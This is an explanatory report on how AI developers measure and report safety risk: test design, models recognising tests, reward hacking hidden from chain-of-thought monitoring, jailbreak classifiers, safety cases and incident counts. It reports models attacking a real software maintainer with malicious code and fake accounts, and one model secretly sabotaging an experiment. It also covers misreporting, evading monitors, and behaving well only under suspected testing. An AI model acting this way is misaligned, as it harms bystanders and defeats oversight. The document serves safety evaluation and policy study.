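The bottom two rows of the table show that more capable models were better at recognising moral considerations but more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. This suggests a difference between knowing what is right and doing it. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measuring it, because intuition had been a poor guide to which test scores would correlate with capability.

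These correlations describe models more than two years old. Newer tests often record what a model does in a long simulated job instead of asking it questions. On AISI's test of this kind, more capable models sometimes behaved worse, so its results carry less risk of safetywashing, though they have other problems.

### What Mythos 5 did and what it said

In the worst of the July runs, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the change. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

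Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this episode for AISI without internet access, using a second AI system to simulate the outside world. They stopped Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code. On long jobs, a model works from a written summary of what it has done so far, and the researchers inserted up to 16 statements into this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

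Once about four statements had been added, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But when the researchers let it carry on, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 statements. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued it in three of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 attacked a stranger despite answering on a questionnaire that it shouldn't, so a developer that relied on the questionnaire would have misjudged how the model behaved. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. Three models showed it clearly when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

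The researchers then tested eight models on 100 new simulated scenarios. In each one, the model had a hacking exercise to complete and an opportunity to attack someone who had nothing to do with the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
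| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 attacked in any run, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would be difficult. A more skilled model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might have attacked. OpenAI's later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, attacked in 7% and 32% of runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues think growing ability may partly explain the rise.

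Finding zero attempted attacks also doesn't rule out a small risk. By the calculation used earlier for refinery explosions, 300 runs without an attempt rule out only attack rates above about 1%. Even that assumes the runs were independent, when they were 100 scenarios run three times each. At a rate of 1%, the model would attempt 10,000 attacks in a million similar jobs.

### Models that recognise a test

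Anthropic's later models, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, attacked far less than Mythos 5. They were also much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently attribute the lower attack rates to the newer models more reliably acting as intended (better alignment), because the models may have behaved well only when they suspected a test.

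A simple calculation shows how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested could affect results. Suppose an AI model never attacks when it suspects a test and otherwise attacks with probability *r*. If it suspects a test in a share *s* of runs, testers will see attacks in *r*(1 − *s*) of their runs. If they see attacks in 1% of runs, *r* is 1% if the model never suspects a test, but 10% if it suspects one 90% of the time. If it always suspects a test, testers will see no attacks whatever *r* is. Testers can't measure *s* precisely, because a model may suspect a test without writing this down.

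XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Both could have contributed. Opus 5.5's record is still better evidence than a high attack rate would have been, since it at least shows that the model can recognise the right behaviour and keep to it throughout a long task.

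A model that believes its surroundings are fake may also be more willing to attack, because it thinks nobody real will be hurt. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, so its 32% figure may overstate what it would do on the real internet.

This excuse deserves some scepticism, however, because Mythos 5 had also described its real victim as simulated. It gave poor reasons, most often that the project contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's Claude models, which many human programmers also keep. All the clearly invalid reasons that the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and suspect, on indirect evidence, that training had rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour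 as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation.

OpenAI reports an increase in "metagaming", its term for a model reasoning about how someone might be grading or overseeing it. It found the increase in capability tests and games as well as in tests of good behaviour. OpenAI notes that this reasoning does no harm in itself but may not remain visible in what models write.

Some misbehaviour may also appear only when a model expects to get away with it. UK AISI raised this possibility about its own sabotage tests, whose results it considered encouraging but limited. In different tests, researchers writing for Anthropic found sabotage by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which objected to an experiment, secretly altered it so that the run only appeared to succeed, and admitted this only when asked directly.

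AISI is working on more realistic tests, the obvious remedy, but models are also getting better at detecting tests. Meanwhile, testers can report how often a model's output expressed suspicion of being tested, so that readers know how far to trust a good score. Monitoring real use avoids much of the problem, though models sometimes mistake real use for a simulation. OpenAI reported this in 0.76% of the internal traffic it examined.

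### Google's accidental penalty

Most of this evidence about suspicion and motives comes from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. A case Google disclosed in October 2026 shows how training can unintentionally damage that evidence.

During training, a model earns rewards for completing tasks, and it sometimes finds a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the work. For example, a model that should repair a faulty program might alter the check that detects the fault. Developers call this reward hacking. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a small training run, not part of any released model, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

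Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's full report. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who tracked only the words would have wrongly thought the problem was going away.

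Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and that the number rose in line with those signs:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

On these assumptions, the number of silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled. The number of shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, much less than 61%, presumably because it still mentioned many of them but used fewer of the telltale words.

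Google also did a comparable run in which the penalty no longer took the model's reasoning into account. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. As with Goodhart's law, the penalty made the model's words a worse guide to its behaviour. The result comes from one small run, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a full-sized model.

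Google cites this case as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A safety report's statement that "our model rarely mentions cheating" is therefore weak evidence unless the developer also says whether training ever rewarded or punished the reasoning, and what it found when it checked the finished work. In this case, Google looked beyond the reasoning and so discovered that shortcuts had become more common.

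A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can also fail when the model has hidden nothing. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a separate incident in which, according to Anthropic's analysis, the company's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's actions because the model's mistaken reasoning made them look acceptable.

### What to report with a score

A reporting standard would require developers to publish the conditions of a test along with the score. AISI's study shows how much such details can change the meaning of a result:

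| Detail that AISI disclosed | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs | It might have attacked in more than 8% of runs if it had been able to continue |
| Safeguards against hacking were off | The rates don't apply to products that have them |
| GPT-6 Astra usually said its tools were returning fabricated results | Its 32% may be too high |
| Another AI model, Opus 5, ran the simulations and classified the results | Opus 5 was also one of the models under test, so its own 1% deserves an independent check |

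A standard of this kind can let readers see when a developer may not have tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous ability, or when a model may have recognised a test, but it can't prevent either. If AISI had published only the percentages, Opus 4.8 at 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7% would have looked almost equally safe, although most of the Opus 4.8 runs ended before the test was over.

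## Can an AI developer show that it has reduced risk, and how can the claim be gamed?

Readers can't tell from test scores or a list of safeguards how much harm to expect. To estimate that, a developer has to take every kind of harm its model might contribute to, multiply the probability of each (*p*) by its severity (*s*), and add up the results:

*R* = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + *p*₃*s*₃ + …

Risk reduction is the value of *R* under a stated baseline minus its actual value. A developer can exaggerate the reduction by overstating the baseline value or understating the actual one.

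The sum matters because a few unlikely harms can outweigh all the common ones. Suppose a model could contribute to only two harms this year: a wave of fraud, which has a 50% chance of happening and would cost £20 million, and an attack on the power grid, which has a 1% chance and would cost £50 billion. The expected costs are £10 million and £500 million. A developer that halves the chance of fraud can truthfully announce that it has halved a risk, but it has cut the total expected cost by only about 1%. If its next model raises the chance of a grid attack from 1% to 1.1%, the expected cost rises by £50 million, ten times what the work on fraud saved.

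### Reduced compared with what?

A developer can choose among at least four baselines. The figures below are invented and use arbitrary units of expected harm per year. They all describe releasing the same new model with the same safeguards.

| Baseline | Harm under the baseline | Harm after the release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model without safeguards | 150 | 112 | 38 lower |
| The developer's previous model | 105 | 112 | 7 higher |
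| No model from this developer | 100 | 112 | 12 higher |
| A rival's unprotected model is already available | 148 | 149 | 1 higher |

Only the first comparison gives a reduction. It is a reasonable way to judge the safeguards, because nothing else differs between the two cases, but a bad way to judge the release, because a developer can get a larger reduction by building a more dangerous model. If the new model would cause 250 units of harm without safeguards and 150 with them, the reduction grows from 38 to 100 even though the harm goes up. The chemical factories exploited the same kind of baseline when they made extra waste gas so that they could destroy it.

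The second comparison shows whether an upgrade made things worse. The third shows how much risk the developer adds to the world, which could be negative if, for instance, defenders use the model to fix more security holes than attackers use it to find. The fourth is the basis of what developers call marginal risk.

### Marginal risk

A marginal risk clause lets a developer relax its safeguards, or ignore a danger, when other people's technology already poses that danger. Before using the clause in its April 2025 framework to relax its requirements, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

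Versions of Anthropic's policy from 2024 and 2025 had a similar footnote, under which the company would also acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI and press the US government to regulate. Meta's 2025 framework built the comparison into its highest threshold. A model reached that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so dangers that existing tools already posed did not count.

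There is a good case for these clauses. If an attacker can get the same answer from a rival's model, a filter on the developer's own model prevents little harm and still blocks some legitimate questions from chemistry students. A careful developer that holds back may also lose customers and influence to a careless one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also argues in a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that a company can raise standards across the industry by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that this works far better if the company is at the frontier.

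Marginal risks don't add up to the total risk. Suppose that five developers have similar unprotected models, which together raise yearly harm by 50 units. Attackers need only one of them, so withdrawing any single model would lower harm by just 2 units. Each developer can truthfully say that it is responsible for 2 units, but the five shares add up to only 10, and no developer accounts for the other 40. The opposite happened with the coal plant, where two climate policies each claimed full credit for the closure.

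The baseline also rises with each release. If each new release makes only 5% more harm possible than the models already on the market, ten releases in a row make 63% more possible than before the first, even though each one passed the marginal test. The clause also depends on a developer's judgement of a rival's safeguards, which the developer sees only from outside. The rival may strengthen its filter a month later, after the developer has already relaxed its own.

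OpenAI's conditions partly address this. The most useful condition is a public announcement, which lets outsiders see that the baseline has changed. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is weak if the rival has almost no safeguards. Marginal risk is a fair measure of whether one release matters, but a developer that reports it without the total risk leaves out most of the danger.

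### A working filter and rising harm

Anthropic's January 2025 test of its classifiers is a good example of measuring a safeguard's effect. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the classifiers as filters trained on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic sent 10,000 artificially generated attack prompts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and adding the classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

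With so many prompts, chance could have moved the 4.4% by only about 0.4 points either way. The use of synthetic prompts and the choice of what counts as a success add larger uncertainties. Under the paper's grading instructions, an answer counts as useful if it covers a minimum number of topics on a checklist, so a different minimum would give a different success rate.

Moving from that rate to harm requires the number of attempts, which the test could not supply. The attempt numbers here are invented:

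| | Attempts | Success rate | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the classifiers | 1,000 | 86% | 860 |
| After, if attempts stay the same | 1,000 | 4.4% | 44 |
| After, if attempts grow to 30,000 | 30,000 | 4.4% | 1,320 |
| The same 30,000 attempts without the classifiers | 30,000 | 86% | 25,800 |

In the third row, the classifiers work exactly as well as in the test and stop 24,480 attacks that would have succeeded against the same model without safeguards. Successful attacks still rise by 460 from the previous year, because the total increases once there are more than about 19,500 attempts.

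Attempts could grow because more people use the model, or because a more capable model is more worth attacking. The filter can also cause some of the growth. An attacker who keeps trying until something works needs about 1.2 attempts on average at a success rate of 86%, and about 23 at 4.4%. If 860 attackers all persisted, they would make 1,000 attempts without the filter and about 19,500 with it, and all 860 would succeed either way. The filter would have cut the success rate by 95% without stopping any of them. Real attackers get bored, lose their accounts or run out of time, so a filter that makes them try 23 times probably does stop many of them, but tests of the filter can't show how many because that depends on the attackers.

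The harm from each successful attack can also change. An answer that gets past a 2026 model's filter may be more useful to an attacker than one from a 2025 model.

Newer results are better, though hard to compare with the 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose first stage uses little compute to screen all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage that uses more. The classifiers also read each answer alongside the conversation that led to it, which makes it harder to hide a dangerous answer by splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no tester got the system to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, whereas the 2025 version had added 0.38 percentage points to refusals. Britain's AISI,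 its American counterpart CAISI and the research group FAR.AI also attacked various versions.

These results concern a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the filter on nearly every question. Attackers could still have gotten answers to some of the eight questions. A developer may have good reasons to switch from one measure to the other between reports, but readers can then no longer follow the trend.

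In the reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei writes that Anthropic has "seen and blocked potential attempts" to misuse its models for biological weapons, which is some evidence that the attackers exist. As with any count of blocked requests, we can't tell from this how many attacks the filters prevented.

### Putting numbers on the whole chain

A quantitative risk model tries to fill in the missing steps. For misuse, it might multiply the number of groups that attempt an attack each year by the chance that an attempt succeeds because of the model, and by the deaths that a successful attack would cause. Nobody has good data on any of these, so modellers ask experts for ranges:

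| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1 | 10 |
| Chance that the model makes an attempt succeed | 1% | 10% |
| Deaths per success | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 10 | 100,000 |

The extremes differ by a factor of 10,000. That overstates the uncertainty, because all three guesses are unlikely to be too low at once. Modellers use Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of random combinations, to see how widely the results spread. If each range in this example has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the errors are independent and symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the result covers a factor of about 280. But experts who read the same articles tend to make the same mistakes, so the real range is probably wider.

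SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to nine kinds of cyberattack. It breaks each attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they cause. The estimates come from human experts, who revised their answers over several rounds, and from language models used to simulate experts. Using models takes little effort, but it is hard to know whether their estimates are any better than the human experts'.

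Even with such a wide range, a developer can sometimes defend the claim "we halved this risk" without being able to defend any estimate of the risk itself. If a filter halves the chance that an attempt succeeds, it halves expected deaths whether the true starting point is 10 or 100,000, because the other steps cancel out when expected deaths with the filter are divided by expected deaths without it. But they cancel out only if the filter doesn't change them, and persistent attackers respond to a filter by making more attempts.

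Rates of misbehaviour are easier to predict than harm. In June 2026 OpenAI described how it forecasts a new model's behaviour before release by simulating its use in about 1.3 million conversations. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, which is very good for this field. But the method could not measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000, and a popular model produces enough messages that such behaviour could still occur every day.

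### Safety cases

Where developers cannot quantify risk, they can make a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear and rail industries have used safety cases for decades. The developer breaks a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. This is more useful than a list of test results because a critic can point to the claim that fails.

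Most claims in an AI safety case take one of three forms: the model cannot cause the harm, the safeguards would stop it, or the model would not try. Anthropic has published several reports that come close to full safety cases about the third, covering sabotage by the model itself. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), written with access to unredacted drafts, agreed with that conclusion.

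Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR (2026) agreed again, but with more reservations. METR considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. It had also found minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, which suggested that they might have missed more. It also worried that the model had behaved well in those tests because it recognised them as tests.

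METR was harsher about another part of Anthropic's February reporting, which covered the danger that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion, even though METR had seen five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

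The August 2026 report has the most elaborate argument so far. Anthropic considers eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model planting flaws in code to help its successors or copying itself onto outside computers. It then divides misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against the developer's intentions, into three kinds:

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's view of likelihood and harm | Would something stop the harm in time? |
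|---|---|---|
| Already known | It exists, but the expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, appearing only in some situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, appearing everywhere | Very unlikely to exist | Only "somewhat likely" |

Anthropic is least confident about stopping severe, pervasive misalignment, the worst kind, so for that kind the argument depends on the models not having it. Four claims support this, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the details of how Anthropic trained these models, and its tests of their behaviour. Anthropic rates this kind of misalignment as "unlikely" based on two of these claims and only "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two, but "very unlikely" overall.

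Several pieces of weaker evidence can support a stronger conclusion if they are independent. If each of the four pieces made hidden misalignment three times less likely, together they would make it 81 times less likely. But the evidence from earlier models and the evidence from behavioural tests both depend on Anthropic having been able to notice a problem, which in turn depends on the report's first claim, that models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight. If that claim is wrong, several others fail too. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations.

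When Anthropic published the report, it also had not yet reviewed the transcripts from AISI's July test, in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The transcripts were highly relevant to the claim that known misalignment would do little harm.

Unlike the risk models, these reports have no error ranges. One reader could take "very low but not negligible" to mean one in a thousand and another could take it to mean one in a million, so no later event could show that the company was wrong. The vague wording protects the developer from having to admit an error, whether or not it was chosen for that reason.

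### Why METR thought the risk was low

In a review for METR in October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues examined the misalignment part of the August report. Their best guess was that, as Anthropic claimed, the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. But they believed this mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

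They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This criticism is serious because a method that would probably produce a low estimate whether or not the risk was low provides little evidence that it is. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

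METR's review was fairly lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR did not inspect the monitoring itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR says that none of its conclusions changed. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can be a real check, citing its staff's social ties with AI companies and its lack of any authority that Anthropic could not revoke. If this criticism is right, it casts more doubt on METR's agreement that the risk is low than on its complaints, which a friendly reviewer would have had little reason to invent.

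In METR's reasoning, the claim that a model poses a low risk is separate from the claim that someone has reduced that risk. Similarly, a house with no gas supply has a low risk of a gas explosion whether or not its leak detector works.

An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is the probability that the model can cause one, times the probability that it tries, times the probability that nothing stops it.

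| | Able to | Tries | Not stopped | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's model | 0.1% | 10% | 50% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Today's model without safeguards | 0.1% | 10% | 100% | 1 in 10,000 |
| A more capable model | 10% | 10% | 50% | 1 in 200 |

The risk is low in the first two rows, and the safeguards make only a small absolute difference. In the third row, the same safeguards and training leave a risk 100 times as high. To bring it back down, the developer would have to go from stopping half of all attempts to stopping 199 in 200.

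By one of the four baselines, Anthropic did not claim a reduction. It raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, although it noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". A company that wanted only to look good could have kept the old wording. But a headline such as "Anthropic and outside reviewers agree risk is low" would be accurate and still hide that the company had raised its own rating.

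An argument that a model poses little risk because its abilities are limited also requires somebody to establish those limits, which has become harder. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. METR could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities with these tasks alone. It still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend and partly because of extra evidence from Anthropic. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

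METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows the same pattern. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR saw far more private evidence this time. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have METR's conclusion about risk but only part of the reasoning. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

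### Counting incidents

Nobody can observe a probability, so one alternative is to count incidents. These are outcomes, or at least near misses, and a developer can't produce a good record just by writing a better argument. But the count depends heavily on how hard people look for incidents.

In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents in which a model had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, and that a fourth incident turned up among them in August. That incident dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with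 signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The count rose from three to four because Anthropic kept looking. A company that had stopped in July would have had the better record.

As with near misses at a refinery, a rising count may only reflect better detection, even when the true number is falling:

| | Incidents that happened | Share detected | Incidents reported |
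|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Year 2 | 60 | 50% | 30 |

In this made-up case, incidents fell by 40% while the reported count rose by 50%. The simplest way for a developer to game an incident count is to stop looking for incidents, which doesn't require a false statement that others could detect.

One way to estimate what a search missed is to run two independent searches and compare them, as ecologists do to estimate fish populations. If one search finds 20 incidents, another finds 30, and 10 appear in both, then the second search found half of the first search's incidents. Its 30 are therefore probably about half of the total, which would be about 60. Anthropic's large scan found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but it was not fully independent because the company already knew what those incidents looked like when it designed the scan. Using Claude to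 check Claude's transcripts is another weakness, since the reviewer may share the blind spots of the model under review.

Developers can also choose the denominator used to turn a count of incidents into a rate. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate looks about 2,500 times safer, but most of the added transcripts came from settings where the model probably had no way to reach an outside system. The relevant denominator is the number of opportunities the model had to do harm. By that standard, AISI's figure for Mythos 5, nine runs out of 43, is more informative than either rate, though it applies only to that test.

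The count may change for reasons unrelated to the model. Anthropic notes that AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests, so future tests should harm fewer outsiders even if the models behave no better. The count also depends on how incidents are classified. In Anthropic's four incidents, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Mowshowitz's list of criticisms of the company includes a letter to Congress that described such incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a position that Anthropic later walked back. Someone compiling a database would record them as testing errors if they accepted the letter's account, but as AI misbehaviour if they rejected it.

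The people who run public incident databases have even less control over what gets counted. The AI Incident Database draws largely on news stories. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. But many more people were using AI and many more journalists were writing about it, so the increase doesn't show whether a typical use became more or less dangerous.

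A lack of incidents is some evidence that a model poses little risk. When METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk, it said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record makes frequent, visible harm unlikely. It is much weaker evidence against sabotage, because a flaw that a model hid in a company's code might do nothing until a later model used it.

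## What should an AI safety report contain, and who should check it?

A developer can advertise a strong filter without saying how dangerous the model behind it is, or publish reassuring test results for a filter that covers only half its products. Misleading readers in either way is harder if a report must cover the safeguard, the test and the remaining risk together. SaferAI, the non-profit that scored the companies' frameworks, had already proposed a way to link the three.

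### Pairing danger with control

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that each developer first set a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, preferably stated as a probability and an amount of harm per year. The developer then tracks key risk indicators, such as the model's score on a hacking test, to measure danger. It also tracks key control indicators, such as the number of conversations that get past the safeguards each month, to measure how well those safeguards hold.

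The thresholds for these indicators come in pairs, one for how dangerous the model is and one for how strong its safeguards must then be. If a model reaches the first and its safeguards can't meet the second, the developer has to pause development. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, needs security level 3 on RAND's scale to keep the risk of about $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

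Any two of the three numbers (tolerance, danger and control) determine the third. A developer that wants to release a more dangerous model therefore has to strengthen its safeguards or openly accept more risk.

Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance, as they do in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that catastrophic failures happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of non-stop flying by one plane. Until regulators set a tolerance for AI, Campos and colleagues ask developers to state their own.

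The hard part is connecting a test score to harm. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which hacking tasks a model would have to manage before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company rose by ten percentage points. A test made up of those tasks would have a clear meaning, but they admit that such links are still difficult to establish. Even without them, if danger rises while control stays flat, a reader can tell that the risk is probably growing.

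One of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored already comes close to this. It gives each risk a score out of 64 before safeguards and another after them. It doesn't set a limit that the second score must stay below, but the researchers say one would be easy to add.

### Proposals for an AI Paris Agreement

Ana Palacio, a former foreign minister of Spain, proposes a climate-style agreement for AI in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026). She likes the Paris Agreement's mix of voluntary pledges, regular updates and mutual pressure, and would add shared evaluation standards, mandatory incident reports and independent tests of the riskiest systems. She would also borrow verification from nuclear non-proliferation because the United States and China trust each other so little. She wants political bodies that can impose consequences.

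A legal paper, *Towards A Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons From The Paris Agreement* (2026), argues that imposing goals on countries doesn't attract more countries to take part, while leaving them completely free to set their own doesn't produce results. It proposes a hybrid that governments would introduce in phases, with technical help for developing countries and separate rules for each domain.

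Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* is sympathetic to the idea but sets out the main objections. Under the Paris Agreement, countries can promise too little or something infeasible, and other governments may hesitate to criticise them for fear of drawing attention to their own failures. The United States and China may be even less willing to restrain themselves on AI than on emissions. According to the article, most experts who compare AI and climate governance would prefer a scientific body like the IPCC to a treaty.

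Some critics would copy a different part of climate policy. An essay in Tech Policy Press favours binding commitments early on, although it concedes that the binding Kyoto Protocol failed to stem global emissions. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) prefers the European Union's system of tradable emission permits. Emissions covered by the system have fallen by roughly 47% since 2005, though regulators issued too many permits at first.

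Most of this debate is about who would join and what would bind them. The Paris Agreement's reporting rules can be considered separately, because a single regulator could apply them to AI developers without a treaty.

### Which Paris rules would carry over

Six of the rules in the UNFCCC decision would be useful in an AI report:

| Paris rule | In an AI report | What it would make harder |
|---|---|---|
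| A fixed table (paragraphs 77 and 79) | The same entries for every developer, with a code for anything missing | Leaving out an awkward result |
| A stated reference value (67) | The earlier model or date that the developer compares with | Switching baselines between reports |
| Disclosed methods (74–76) | How many attempts, which tools and how much time the testers had | Passing off a weak test as a strong one |
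| Recalculation (28 and 43) | Any new test also run on the previous model | Using an easier test to show progress |
| Notice of dropped measures (87) | A list of safeguards that the developer has removed, with reasons | Removing one quietly |
| Continued reporting (33) | An entry in every later report for any risk that still exists | Dropping a risk after a bad result |

The table should have a fixed format. The OECD's flexible format made reports hard to compare and, as Munkhbayar and colleagues found, left uncertainty about their purpose and audience. Similarly, Wang and colleagues say that a company's promises should specify what evidence would show that it has kept them.

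Recalculation would be more work for a developer than for a government. A country can re-estimate its 1990 methane emissions from old landfill records, but a developer has to run the new test on the old model, so it must keep that model and its safeguards in working order. The rule on dropped measures would also need strengthening, since it is only a recommendation (a "should") under the Paris Agreement.

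Copying the climate rules on indicators would be a mistake. Countries choose their own indicators, and paragraph 149 bars reviewers from questioning the choice. Under the same rules, an AI developer could track its progress by the size of its safety team, and reviewers could only check that it had counted correctly. Governments wanted this protection because they are sovereign. Because companies are not sovereign, a regulator can choose their indicators or let reviewers reject them.

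The phrase "to the extent possible" would also weaken AI safety reports. It let countries leave out what their policies had achieved, and it would let developers leave out their estimates of remaining risk. Reporting every two years would be too slow, because developers release new models far more often.

The comparison with climate reporting fails partly because AI risks have no common unit. Paragraph 37 requires every country to convert its emissions to carbon dioxide equivalent using the same published factors, but no such factors exist for converting fraud, cyberattacks and pathogens into one another. This is also a problem for tradable permits, since a permit has to allow a definite quantity of something. A regulator could issue permits for computing power, but that is only a proxy for danger.

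Scientists can also check some emissions reports by measuring the air, which is how they found far more HFC-23 than factories had reported. No similar measurement exists for the harm that one company's AI model has caused, so anyone who checks an AI report needs access to the company's models and records.

### One row of a report

The figures in this example are invented. The threat is that criminals use a model to break into companies' networks and demand a ransom.

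| Entry | What the report says |
|---|---|
| Safeguard | A filter that blocks requests for help with hacking |
| Coverage | On in every product except one for vetted security firms, which an estimated 5% of criminal groups could get into |
| Test of danger | Without the filter, the model took over 12 of 20 practice networks, with ten attempts at each (previous model: 6 of 20) |
| Test of the safeguard | 6 of 50 testers got past the filter within two days |
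| Estimated remaining risk | £33 million of damage a year, with a 90% range of £4 million to £290 million |
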